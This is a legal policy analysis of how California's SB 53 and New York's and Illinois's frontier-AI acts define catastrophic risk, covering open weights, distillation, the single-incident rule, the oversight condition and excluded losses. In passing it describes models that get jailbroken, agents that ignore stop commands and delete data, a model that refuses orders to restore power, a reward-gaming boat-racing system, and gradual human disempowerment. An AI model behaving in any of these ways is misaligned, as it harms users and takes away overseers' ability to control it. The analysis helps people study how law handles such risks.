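Safeguards also vary in quality before anyone alters the weights. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that testing by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found some models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jailbreaking means getting round a model's refusals with carefully worded requests. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the finding is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. Still, refusals that fail against a carefully worded request are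 unlikely to stop somebody who can retrain the model. The gap between companies also shows that a developer's choices affect how well its safeguards work, at least against attackers who use only prompts.

The case for leaving open developers alone is that they don't control what others do with their models. In September 2024, the Computer & Communications Industry Association joined a coalition asking Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 (CCIA, 2024). The coalition argued that the bill would make developers liable for other people's models "even if they had no role in building that other model", and would end open releases of large models. It wanted the law to punish the people who cause harm, and said existing law already does so.

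Critics can answer that punishment comes too late when an attack has killed thousands, and means little if the attacker is dead or beyond the reach of the courts. Publishing the weights is also the last point at which a well-resourced company controls what happens. If the company doesn't examine the effects of modification at that point, these laws don't require anyone who later modifies or builds on the model to do so.

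The coalition's objection was serious against SB 1047, which could have prohibited a company from releasing a model because of what other people might do with it. The objection is much weaker against SB 53, which requires the company to assess that risk and publish a summary, but then lets it release the model. A frank assessment might still help victims in a later negligence suit, and a company that publishes its weights has fewer safeguards to describe, but neither problem makes open release impossible.

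If anything, the acts require too little of a company when it decides to publish a model's weights. A company might first offer a model through its own website, with filters in place, and publish the weights six months later. The acts require a transparency report for a "new frontier model" or a "substantially modified version", and identical weights are arguably neither. The company's framework must cover how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model, and publishing the weights is a form of deployment. A careful company would therefore reassess the risk without the filters, but the acts do not clearly require it to publish a new report.

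The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, says a developer makes a "substantial modification" when it significantly changes how it deploys a model and the change makes a risk assessment necessary. The bill's examples are releasing weights and enabling a new fine-tuning capability.

### Small models trained on large ones

A developer can also pass on a model's abilities without sharing its weights, through "knowledge distillation", in which someone trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Suppose Company D asks A's model a million questions and trains a small model on the answers, using 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the statutory threshold. The small model is good enough at chemistry to guide a poisoner.

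D's model is not a frontier model. The rule for counting operations includes fine-tuning and other changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but D trained a new model and never had the weights of A's model. The operations used to train A's model therefore don't count toward D's total. D has no duties under the acts unless it has also trained a frontier model, and even then the acts don't require D to assess this small model before release.

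A probably has no duty to consider the risk either. Its model contributed to the harm, perhaps decisively, but the definition covers only incidents in which a frontier model does something on the list, and here D's smaller model gave the help. A lawyer could argue that A's model assisted the poisoner indirectly, but that would be a very loose reading of the definition.

B's stripped copy remains a frontier model because the original training run still counts toward it. D's distilled model is outside the definition, even if it gives equally dangerous advice, because D copied answers instead of weights.

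The gap will matter more as small models improve. The Carnegie Endowment warned that algorithmic breakthroughs and efficiency gains could produce more capable and riskier models below 10^26 operations. Some dangerous systems have never needed that much computation. The California committee cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Making the molecules would require much more than a design, but the researchers needed only a small change to a specialised system that the acts would not cover.

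In one of SB 53's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. For now, the act only encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller foundation models.

New York's June 2025 text went further by counting a distilled model as a frontier model if the computing power for it cost more than $5 million. But its duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent over $100 million on computing power for training frontier models. An outsider that spent $6 million on distilling A's model would have made a frontier model without taking on any duties.

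The clause would have had more effect on A. A's safety protocol would have had to describe tests of whether others could use its model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Distilled models above the $5 million threshold counted as frontier models, so A would have had to consider who was collecting its model's answers and why. The amended act has neither the distillation clause nor this testing requirement.

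Legislators have practical reasons to leave distillation out. Many distilled models are cheap, useful and harmless, and a regulator may struggle to prove whose answers a company trained on. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid that problem of proof, since it would apply to a dangerous small model however its developer made it. The California committee expected the Department of Technology to be able to recommend such criteria in its annual reports, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

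## What does the single-incident requirement leave out?

The phrase "arising from a single incident" probably excludes more harm from the three state laws than any express exclusion. It matters whenever many small harms add up to an enormous total. The sentence containing the phrase has two possible meanings, so a reader has to work out which harms the phrase applies to before asking what an incident is.

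### Must the deaths come from one incident too?

The definition gives a casualty threshold (more than 50 people) and then a property threshold (more than $1 billion). In all three states' texts, "arising from a single incident" comes directly after the word "property", without a comma. The phrase might therefore limit only the property damage, in which case deaths would count even if they happened one at a time over several years.

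The list of dangerous conduct belongs to the same phrase, which continues "involving a frontier model doing any of the following". If the phrase limits only property damage, the deaths don't have to result from anything on the list either. Catastrophic risk could then include the risk that a frontier model would materially contribute to 51 separate suicides, or to 51 deaths after bad medical advice.

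Courts have two canons, or rules of thumb, for interpreting a modifier at the end of a list. Under the rule of the last antecedent, the modifier ordinarily applies only to the item just before it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), in which a former elevator operator sought disability benefits. The law denied benefits to anyone who could still do her previous work or any other substantial work "which exists in the national economy". She argued that her old job had almost disappeared, but the Court accepted the government's view that the quoted words described only the other work. Wiggin and Dana, a law firm, recounts Justice Antonin Scalia's example of parents who leave a teenage son alone and warn him not to throw a party or do anything else that damages the house. If he throws a party, he is in trouble even if the house is unharmed.

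Under the series-qualifier canon, the modifier applies to every item. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), about a man who kept getting login alerts for a Facebook account he had never opened. A 1991 law restricted equipment that could "store or produce" phone numbers for dialling, "using a random or sequential number generator". The Court held that the phrase beginning with "using" applied to storing as well as producing, so the law did not cover Facebook's system. It relied on the canon, the comma before "using", and the fact that the two verbs formed one compact clause with a shared object.

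Five years earlier, in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court had taken the opposite approach. A sentencing law listed three kinds of earlier conviction: aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, and "abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". The majority applied "involving a minor or ward" only to the third offence, so a man who had abused an adult received the longer sentence. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in dissent that someone who hopes to meet an actor, director or producer "involved with the new Star Wars movie" means an actor from that movie. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the majority opinion in both *Lockhart* and *Duguid*, so judges evidently have considerable discretion in applying the canons.

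On grammar alone, the property-only reading of SB 53 is defensible. The statute lacks the comma that helped Facebook, and California's Supreme Court treated such a comma as evidence that a qualifier applies to every item before it in *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982). The two harms are also less tightly joined than "store or produce", since each has its own number and noun.

But neither canon is binding. *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent*, an article in *Judicature*, describes that canon as "merely another aid" to finding a law's meaning. In *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon*, Crews (2021) agrees with Justice Samuel Alito that the *Duguid* majority used the series-qualifier canon too much like a rule.

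The rest of the sentence is a better guide, and it strongly supports applying the phrase to both harms. If the phrase applied only to property damage, expert help with a biological weapon would be relevant only if the weapon destroyed property, and murder and assault would be on the list only because they can damage property. The legislature is very unlikely to have meant that.

The legislative history supports the same conclusion. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the two harms in separate bullet points, then wrote, "Such harm must arise from a single incident". Law firms have read the sentence the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine puts a comma before "arising" in its summary, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the phrase to both deaths and damage. California's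 instruction to construe the act liberally is the best argument on the other side, but it probably can't justify a reading that makes half the list pointless.

### How many incidents is it?

No state defines "single incident", although earlier drafters had addressed related events. AGORA's copy of SB 1047 covered damage from a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, and its entry for crimes by a poorly supervised model did not limit the number of incidents. SB 53 covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it in July 2025, but the September amendments deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". Courts often treat such a deletion as evidence that lawmakers rejected what the words covered, so a developer can argue that a scheme made up of many incidents no longer qualifies.

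Fraud shows how much that changes. Suppose an unsupervised model cheats 20,000 people out of $100,000 each:

20,000 × $100,000 = $2 billion

If each fraud is a separate incident, none of them meets the definition, because each loss is only one ten-thousandth of the threshold. An unsupervised model that steals $1.1 billion from one bank in one transfer does meet it, although it takes little more than half as much money as the frauds do in total, and the bank can bear the loss far better than the fraud victims can.

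The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act had no single-incident requirement, so the 20,000 frauds could have counted together. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares that text with SB 53.

Insurers have argued for decades about how to count events, because many policies set a limit for each "occurrence". The best-known dispute followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. A group led by the property developer Larry Silverstein had leased the World Trade Center that July and insured it for about $3.5 billion per occurrence. Two planes hit the towers about a quarter of an hour apart. Silverstein claimed about $7 billion for two occurrences, but the insurers said there had been only one.

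The answer depended on which draft form each insurer had accepted, which the courts had to decide because the final policies had not been issued when the planes struck. One form defined an occurrence as all losses from one cause or "one series of similar causes", and in 2003 a federal appeals court held that the attack was a single occurrence under this definition. Another form did not define the term, and the court left the question to a jury. In 2004, a jury decided that there had been two occurrences for nine insurers. The most Silverstein could recover was about $4.6 billion.

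Like the form without a definition, the state AI acts don't define "incident." New York's oversight office could use its rulemaking power to define the term, but until then courts could disagree about whether the same attack is one incident or two.

New York and California may also count incidents differently. In *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007), New York's highest court considered thousands of claims from people exposed to asbestos in the company's turbines. General Electric argued that the claims arose from one occurrence, its failure to warn. The court held that each person's exposure was a separate occurrence because the exposures happened at different times and places. California courts put more weight on the underlying cause. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), a California appeals court held that hundreds of thefts of diesel fuel might be one occurrence if they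 were part of a single organised scheme.

The 20,000 frauds probably fall outside the definition in both California and New York. By analogy with insurance cases, courts could count them as one incident in Los Angeles and 20,000 in New York, under identical wording. But the analogy is limited, because courts tend to read unclear insurance policies in favour of the customer, and California's legislature deleted the word "scheme" from SB 53.

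### One bad update, thousands of victims

A flawed model update is a harder case because it has one cause and many separate effects. Suppose a developer releases an update that makes its software agents ignore commands to stop, and in one morning the agents delete $20,000 worth of data from each of 60,000 customers, or $1.2 billion in total. Evading a user's control is on the statutory list, so whether the harm qualifies depends on whether the deletions count as one incident or many.

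People would naturally count many failures with a shared cause as one incident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and people generally spoke of it as one outage.

A developer could reply that the statute refers to an incident of a model "doing" something, and that here the model did it 60,000 times in 60,000 accounts. The reply has some force. If a shared cause were always enough, the requirement would exclude nothing, because everything a model ever did could be traced to its release and counted as one incident. A sensible court would probably look for both a shared cause and closeness in time. On that approach, the Monday morning is one incident, but the same fault appearing in a few accounts a week for two years probably isn't.

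The table shows how this approach applies to several cases, compared with the July 2025 wording. Each case assumes that the model's conduct is one of the listed kinds.

| Case | Total harm | "Single incident" | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transfer steals $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | Counts | Counts |
| One model, following one script, commits 20,000 frauds | $2 billion | Probably does not count | Counts as a scheme |
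| A model releases one computer worm, which damages 3,000 companies in a weekend | $4 billion | Probably counts | Counts |
| A faulty update causes losses to 60,000 customers in one morning | $1.2 billion | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| The same fault causes the same losses over two years | $1.2 billion | Probably does not count | Unclear |
| A cult with expert help from a model carries out ten chemical attacks in a year, killing 12 people each time | 120 deaths | Probably does not count | Counts as a course of conduct |

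The last case is the most troubling, because it involves deliberate mass killing with chemical weapons, which the legislature plainly wanted developers to consider. Most developers will consider it anyway, because a model that can help with ten small attacks can usually help with a large one, and the risk of a large attack is enough to bring the model's weapons abilities into the assessment. The requirement narrows the assessment of fraud and hacking more, because someone may be able to carry out thousands of small attacks of these kinds but no very large one.

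### Catastrophes without an event

Researchers require a catastrophe to be a single event less often than these statutes do. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines catastrophic risk by scale, as widespread harm such as the deaths of several million people or a severe breakdown of the world's social and political order. That death toll is far higher than 50, but the deaths don't have to come from one incident.

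Chin examines six such risks. Three of them (weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control) are the usual subjects of AI companies' own safety tests and correspond closely to the statutory list. The other three are gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Chin also notes that when many AI systems interact, it may be impossible to trace a harm to any one of them. A developer's assessment under the state laws starts from what its own model might do in one incident, so such harm is easy to miss.

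Cyberattacks come closest to the harms on the statutory list. If an unsupervised model attacked 400 small towns in a year and did $10 million of damage each time, the total would be $4 billion, but no single attack would exceed 1% of the threshold. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that many smaller harms of this sort could together lead to catastrophe. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises the argument, AI systems would gradually wear down key economic and political systems, leaving them with little resilience and more likely to collapse. The final collapse might look like a single incident, but most of the damage that made it possible would have come earlier.

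Deaths linked to chatbots are another kind of diffuse harm. One person might die after following a model's dangerous medical advice in March, and another, in a different state, might kill himself in June after weeks of conversation with the same model. Even several hundred such deaths would be separate incidents. Most would also fall outside the listed conduct, since encouraging a delusion usually isn't murder or assault.

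The California committee's own September 2025 analysis discussed at length a harm that the definition hardly covers, the erosion of shared knowledge. It cited studies finding that chatbots can be more persuasive than humans, and a secret experiment in which bots posed as people on Reddit to change users' minds. It also quoted Dan Hendrycks's warning that persuasive AI could "erode consensus reality" and people's ability to cooperate. Nobody could date this erosion to a single incident or show that it caused a billion dollars in property damage.

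### How gradual disempowerment is supposed to work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed theory of a catastrophe with no single incident. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever rebelled and AI capabilities never jumped suddenly.

Their starting point is that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them. People do this openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems need human work and thought to function. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if the government relied mainly on taxes from AI companies' profits.

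Kulveit and colleagues develop the argument most fully for the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and around 60% of output pays for labour. Workers spend what they earn, so companies make what people want. If AI does the work more cheaply, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to serve them. A manager who insists on careful human oversight loses business to a competitor who doesn't. Young people and employers expect this and invest less in human skills, which speeds up the change.

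The changes then reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money persuading governments and the public to allow more replacement. At first, people might be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems had outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

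The argument is speculative at several points. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress through 2026 partly supports that assumption, but the theory also depends on voters and governments failing to respond for a long time, even as the effects become obvious. States already redistribute a lot of income, and they could tax AI companies and pay their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same economic pressures would weaken the political will to do so. This is possible, but their explanation of how it could happen is more convincing than their case that it would.

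Even if the theory is right, deleting the single-incident requirement would not make the three laws cover gradual disempowerment. A company that replaces its accountants with software commits none of the listed crimes, and deaths or property damage might not appear until the process was nearly complete. It would also be very hard to show that any one developer had contributed materially to it. Deleting the requirement would add only harms that meet the rest of the definition, such as a long campaign of fraud or hacking.

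### Why require an incident at all?

The simplest defence of the requirement is that if lawmakers added up all harm over time, every popular model would count as a catastrophic risk just because many people use it. Suppose a billion people use a model, and one in ten million is seriously injured each year after following its advice. That is 100 injuries a year, twice the number in the definition, from a product that might still be safer than the alternatives. If such injuries counted, developers would fill their risk assessments with ordinary product complaints, and officials would have more trouble finding a warning about a pathogen.

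A single incident also makes it easier to establish cause. Investigators can examine the logs of one attack to find out which model did what. If fraud rises by 10% across a country, they may never learn how much of the increase came from AI, let alone from one company's model.

Reporting duties also need a starting point. California's deadline runs from "discovering" a critical safety incident. In the New York State Senate's text, the deadline runs from when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. Those deadlines make sense for a break-in at a power company but would be much harder to apply to a slow rise in losses that crossed $1 billion at some point in the autumn.

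Many small harms also differ from one disaster because people can intervene after the first few, provided someone notices the pattern. After the first hundred frauds, banks can warn their customers and the developer can close the accounts involved, but the release of a pathogen leaves no such opportunity. Fraud patterns can be hard to notice because victims complain to different banks and police forces. The developer may be best placed to connect the cases, but it has no duty under the acts to look for them if it concludes that they are separate incidents.

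These are good reasons not to count every harm a model ever causes, but weaker reasons for rejecting the July 2025 wording. The list of conduct already excludes most ordinary product harm, such as bad medical advice. "Scheme" and "course of conduct" still require a connection between events that an investigator could look for. The reporting deadline would have been harder to apply, but a developer could have reported once it knew that connected losses had passed the threshold. By dropping the two phrases, the legislature gained some clarity but lost coverage of campaigns that closely resemble what it was trying to prevent.

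### Can other law deal with diffuse harm?

Defenders of a narrow definition can answer that frontier AI laws don't have to cover every harm, because other laws still apply. Consumer-protection law in particular was made for harm that is small for each person but large in total. An attorney general can bring one case on behalf of thousands of customers without showing that they were all harmed in the same incident.

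Lawsuits against OpenAI are now testing that answer. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

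The suits fit chatbot deaths much better than the AI acts do. The states can rely on what OpenAI told its customers and how it designed the product, so they don't need to show 51 deaths in one place, a listed crime, or a certain amount of computing power behind the model. If the states win, courts can order changes to the product as well as penalties, and the evidence may show what the company knew.

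Penalties under California's unfair competition law can also be larger than those under SB 53. The unfair competition law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 20,000 misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

The 20,000 frauds are a harder case, because the people cheated may never have been the developer's customers. A state would have to show that the developer itself did something deceptive or unfair, such as advertising safeguards it knew did not work. New York's consumer statute used to prohibit only deceptive practices, but since 17 February 2026 it has also covered "unfair" and "abusive" ones, as Carlton Fields' *What Insurers Should Expect from 2026 Amendments to N.Y. Gen. B.L. § 349* explains. The state could now argue that it is unfair to sell a model that criminals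 can easily turn to fraud, even if the developer told no lies, but it isn't clear that a court would agree.

Victims can sue for negligence or for a defective product, but each must normally prove that a particular company's model caused the loss. Someone cheated by an anonymous chatbot may not know whose model it was. California's Supreme Court relaxed this rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women could not identify the manufacturer, so the court allowed them to recover from several companies in proportion to market share. Courts have rarely extended the idea, and it fits AI models badly because they differ from one another far more than the pills did. Victims also can't sue for a breach of the RAISE Act itself, because it creates no private right of action.

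Lawsuits can do very little about the erosion of shared knowledge. A state can sue a company that lies about its chatbot, but the First Amendment protects much misleading or divisive speech, and no plaintiff could show how much of a society's distrust came from one product. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder for a court to remedy because it would consist largely of lawful choices by employers, customers and officials. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the courts would also be among the institutions losing their connection to human interests.

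Even lawsuits that work well can come too late to prevent harm. Florida sued about three and a half years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, after the deaths described in the complaints. A court can order a company to stop a harmful practice, but a state usually needs evidence of the practice before it can ask for that order. The frontier AI acts were supposed to add a duty to look for danger before release, but they mostly don't require this for diffuse harm.

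This gap seems odd given the California committee's main historical example. To explain why developers should have to disclose what they know about risk, the committee repeated the working group's comparison with tobacco companies, which concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. Smoking has killed millions of people, one at a time over decades. If an AI developer's own research found that its model was causing similarly slow, scattered harm, SB 53 would not require the company to publish the finding.

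## Which kinds of conduct and loss are not on the list?

Even a disaster that kills hundreds of people at once counts under the three state laws only if a frontier model did one of three things: gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounted to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. No clause extends this list to other conduct that is equally dangerous. The laws also count only harm to people and property, and they exclude falling share prices from the property total.

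### Help counts for only four kinds of weapon

The weapons entry covers a model's help with a mass killing only if the attack uses one of the four kinds of weapon it names, which do not include bombs, guns or armed drones. In 1995, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, more than three times the number the acts require, with a truck bomb made largely from fertiliser. The entry would not cover expert coaching from a frontier model for a similar attack. Federal criminal law, by contrast, includes ordinary bombs in its definition of a "weapon of mass destruction".

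The murder entry probably doesn't cover a model that knowingly coached a bomber either, though a lawyer might argue that it does. In California, a person who helps a killer and shares the intent to kill is also guilty of murder, so the model might have committed murder if it were human. But the entry applies only if no human meaningfully supervised the conduct, and here the bomber asks the questions and decides what to do with the answers. The weapons entry would also be largely redundant if the murder entry already covered help with every kind of killing.

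The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that everything on the list once required expert knowledge. That supports leaving out truck bombs, which amateurs have built for decades, but it is a weaker reason to leave out drones. A model that let one person fly 500 armed drones at once would give him an ability that only armies had before, yet probably none of the entries would apply if he launched the drones and supervised the attack.

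### When is there "no meaningful human oversight"?

The full condition is "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On an ordinary reading, all three must be missing, so an attack is not on the list if a person supervises it, even if they never intervene. None of the acts defines "meaningful". A hacker who approves every step is clearly supervising. One who tells a model to break into a company's network overnight and reads the results in the morning arguably isn't, although he chose the target. A hacker who checks in once an hour is harder to classify.

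The acts also don't specify whose oversight matters. "Oversight" could mean supervision by somebody trying to keep the model safe, in which case a criminal directing the model at a victim would not be providing it. California's legislative findings, as reproduced in AGORA, give this reading some support because they refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give AI-enabled hacking as an example. New York's findings, in the State Senate's text, mention catastrophic risks without those examples, so the argument is weaker there.

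Even in California, this argument is probably not strong enough. A court would most likely hold that a person who directs an attack supervises it, because the words "intervention" and "supervision" naturally cover a criminal's actions. The July 2025 draft also covered a model able to "assist in" a cyberattack, but the legislature removed those words.

The entry on evading control, which applies to a model that evades its developer or its user, doesn't fill the gap. If a hacker tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, one could argue that the model has evaded its developer, but it was the hacker who got round the developer's safeguards, and the model did what its user wanted.

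In explaining the cyberattack entry, the committee pointed out that a frontier model can write the code for a virus as well as find and exploit weaknesses on its own. But the enacted list does not include writing a virus for a person to use.

### How people used AI agents in 2026

The oversight condition matters because people are directing the AI-assisted attacks that officials described in late 2026. On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) also reports that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

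The FBI's notice centres on ARTEX, an open-source AI program for testing whether a computer system can withstand attack. Criminals were abusing it within weeks of its release in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The program automates the work from surveying a network to stealing data, but people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after 8 October. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers.

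News coverage of this notice shows how hard the condition will be to apply. The Hacker News described the AI as autonomous in its headline, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), while ThreatRoundup added in its headline that humans still aim it. The FBI described a shift to "largely automated" attacks, according to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026). A largely automated attack still involves humans, and under the acts even a small human role may be enough to exclude it if that role is meaningful.

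*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen the increase since September and found that AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave the typical attacker no new capability. Attackers combined these tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Some of the cheap models may fall below the acts' computing threshold, which would put those attacks outside the acts regardless of the oversight condition. The condition matters when attackers use a frontier model.

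These reports show how attackers work but don't document catastrophic losses. The FBI named no victims and didn't say how many incidents there were. Thefts above the statutory threshold do happen, though. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. If hackers repeated that theft with a frontier model working under their supervision, the loss would be large enough and theft is on the list, but the definition would exclude it because humans directed the model. The NCSC's head expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*.

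The condition has its greatest effect on incident reporting. Suppose two gang members take turns watching AI agents shut down a hospital chain's computers, and 60 patients die. The model's developer discovers what happened from its logs. Nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of the model, and the model did not deceive its developer. Because people supervised the attack, the deaths are probably not the result of a catastrophic risk either. If so, the developer has no duty to report them under any of the three acts, but it would have one if the gang had left the agents alone all night.

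The condition has less effect on risk assessments, because a developer must still consider whether its model could carry out such an attack without supervision. Tests for that also reveal much of what the model could do for a gang supervising it. The condition leaves a larger gap for models that are good at assisting with an attack but cannot yet finish one alone.

### Fatal failures and missing crimes

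A model can also kill many people by performing a task badly. Suppose an electricity company lets a frontier model balance its grid. During a heatwave, the model misjudges demand and cuts power to a city, killing 90 people. Nobody built a weapon or attacked a computer, and the model did not evade anyone's control.

The remaining possibility is murder. The test under the acts is whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it, but the acts don't specify what to assume that human knew or intended. An operator who made an honest mistake would not be guilty of a crime. A grossly careless one might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, which is not on the list. Only an operator who knew of the danger to life and consciously disregarded it might be guilty of murder. However, if the company had ordered the model to restore the power and the model had refused, the deaths could count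 under the entry on evading control.

The committee warned that a flaw in one of a few widely used models could cause failures across healthcare or finance. It also described a system that Dario Amodei trained to play a boat-racing game, which learned to score more points by driving in circles and hitting other boats than by winning the race. The committee thought such a mismatch between human intent and a system's instructions could be catastrophic in critical roles. But the list covers only models that escape control, which leaves out a system like this one that is pursuing the goal it was given.

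The list also omits most crimes. For example, an unsupervised model controlling warehouse robots might deliberately start fires that destroy $2 billion of goods without injuring anyone. That would be arson if a human did it, and arson is not on the list, although theft and extortion are.

Mass manipulation is also not on the list, even when it causes deaths in a single incident. A person might use a model to make convincing fake emergency broadcasts about a collapsing dam, and 70 people might die in the crush as they flee. This would not count, even if a court considered it murder, because a person ran the deception.

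### What SB 1047 would have covered

The final text of SB 1047 in AGORA covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure if a model conducted them or provided "precise instructions" for them, whether or not the model was supervised. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety in California. SB 53 is broader in one respect, because an unsupervised attack on any target can count.

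SB 1047's entry for other crimes was much longer, covering nearly any crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including soliciting or aiding such a crime. It applied only if the model acted with "limited" human oversight, so harm done under some supervision could still count. The bill also had a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

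The table gives the most natural reading of both texts for harms large enough to meet either threshold.

| Event | SB 53 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| A gang supervises a model's attack on a power grid | Probably does not count | Counts |
| A gang supervises a model's attack on a film studio | Probably does not count | Counts if the supervision was limited |
| An unsupervised model attacks the same studio | Counts | Counts |
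| A model's error causes a deadly blackout | Usually does not count | Counts if oversight was limited and a human would have been criminally negligent |
| An unsupervised model burns down warehouses | Does not count | Counts |
| A model coaches a truck bomber | Probably does not count | May count, at least under the catch-all |

### A trillion dollars that adds nothing

Each act states in a single sentence that lost equity value is not property damage. California repeats the rule in its whistleblower chapter. The Illinois General Assembly put it in the section on civil penalties but worded it to apply to the whole act. New York gives it a separate section (New York State Senate, *Loss of equity*, 2026).

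Suppose thousands of trading agents built on the same frontier model react to a false news report by selling shares. Each wave of sales sets off another, and American companies lose $1 trillion in market value in an afternoon. Simpler trading programs helped cause a similar fall on 6 May 2010, although prices mostly recovered the same day.

Selling shares after reading a false report is not on the list of conduct, so this case is excluded even without the equity rule. If an unsupervised model caused the same fall by breaking into a stock exchange and corrupting its records, that would be a cyberattack, which is on the list, but the equity rule would still exclude the fall. If repairing the exchange cost $200 million, only that sum would count, which is a fifth of what the definition requires.

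The rule excludes a fall in share value, but not the loss of the shares themselves. If the model transferred $1.5 billion of shares out of investors' accounts, the owners would have lost property, and the full amount should count.

The rule against counting lost share value prevents double counting. An attack that destroys a $2 billion factory may also lower the value of its owner's shares by about $2 billion, and adding the two figures would count one loss twice. The list of conduct already excludes ordinary competition, which can also cause share prices to fall. Nvidia, for example, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. The rule therefore changes the result only when a model has done something on the list. In those cases, a pensioner who has to sell shares while the price is low suffers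 a real loss that the acts do not count.

### Bonds, bank deposits and cryptocurrency

Bonds, bank deposits and bitcoin are not equity, because bonds and deposits are debts and a bitcoin gives its holder no share in any business. All three are probably "intangible property", which the acts include, so stealing them would count. It is harder to say whether a fall in their price would count.

If lawmakers needed a special rule to exclude falling share prices, a fall in the price of other property presumably counts. Suppose the attack on the exchange also cuts the value of corporate bonds by $30 billion. The bond losses would then be 30 times the threshold, while the trillion dollars lost on shares would add nothing. Alternatively, a lower price may never count as "damage" to property. The committee wrote that the equity amendment "clarifies" the bill, which suggests that share losses had never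 counted, but it also listed the amendment among the bill's new exemptions. Counting the bond losses is the more natural reading, because otherwise the equity rule would have no effect. But treating bonds and shares differently is hard to defend, since the reasons for ignoring share prices also apply to bond prices.

Bank deposits normally keep their face value, so the issue arises when an attack makes a bank fail. Customers' losses above the insured amount should count, but shareholders' losses would not. A falling bitcoin price raises the same question as a falling bond price. Digital tokens that represent company shares are probably equity.

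Lost income may be a larger gap. An unsupervised attack could close several ports for a week and cost businesses $3 billion in sales without destroying any equipment or data. A company's expected sales are not clearly its property. SB 1047 referred simply to "damage", and the committee paraphrased SB 53's threshold as damage to "rights in money or property". SB 53 as enacted mentions only property, so a developer could argue that the $3 billion doesn't count.

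### Rivers, votes and rights

Some serious harms cannot meet the thresholds because they physically injure no one and damage little that anyone owns. Suppose an unsupervised model hacks a chemical plant and releases waste that kills most of the life in a river. The clean-up might cost $80 million, and the dead fish may add little or nothing to that figure.

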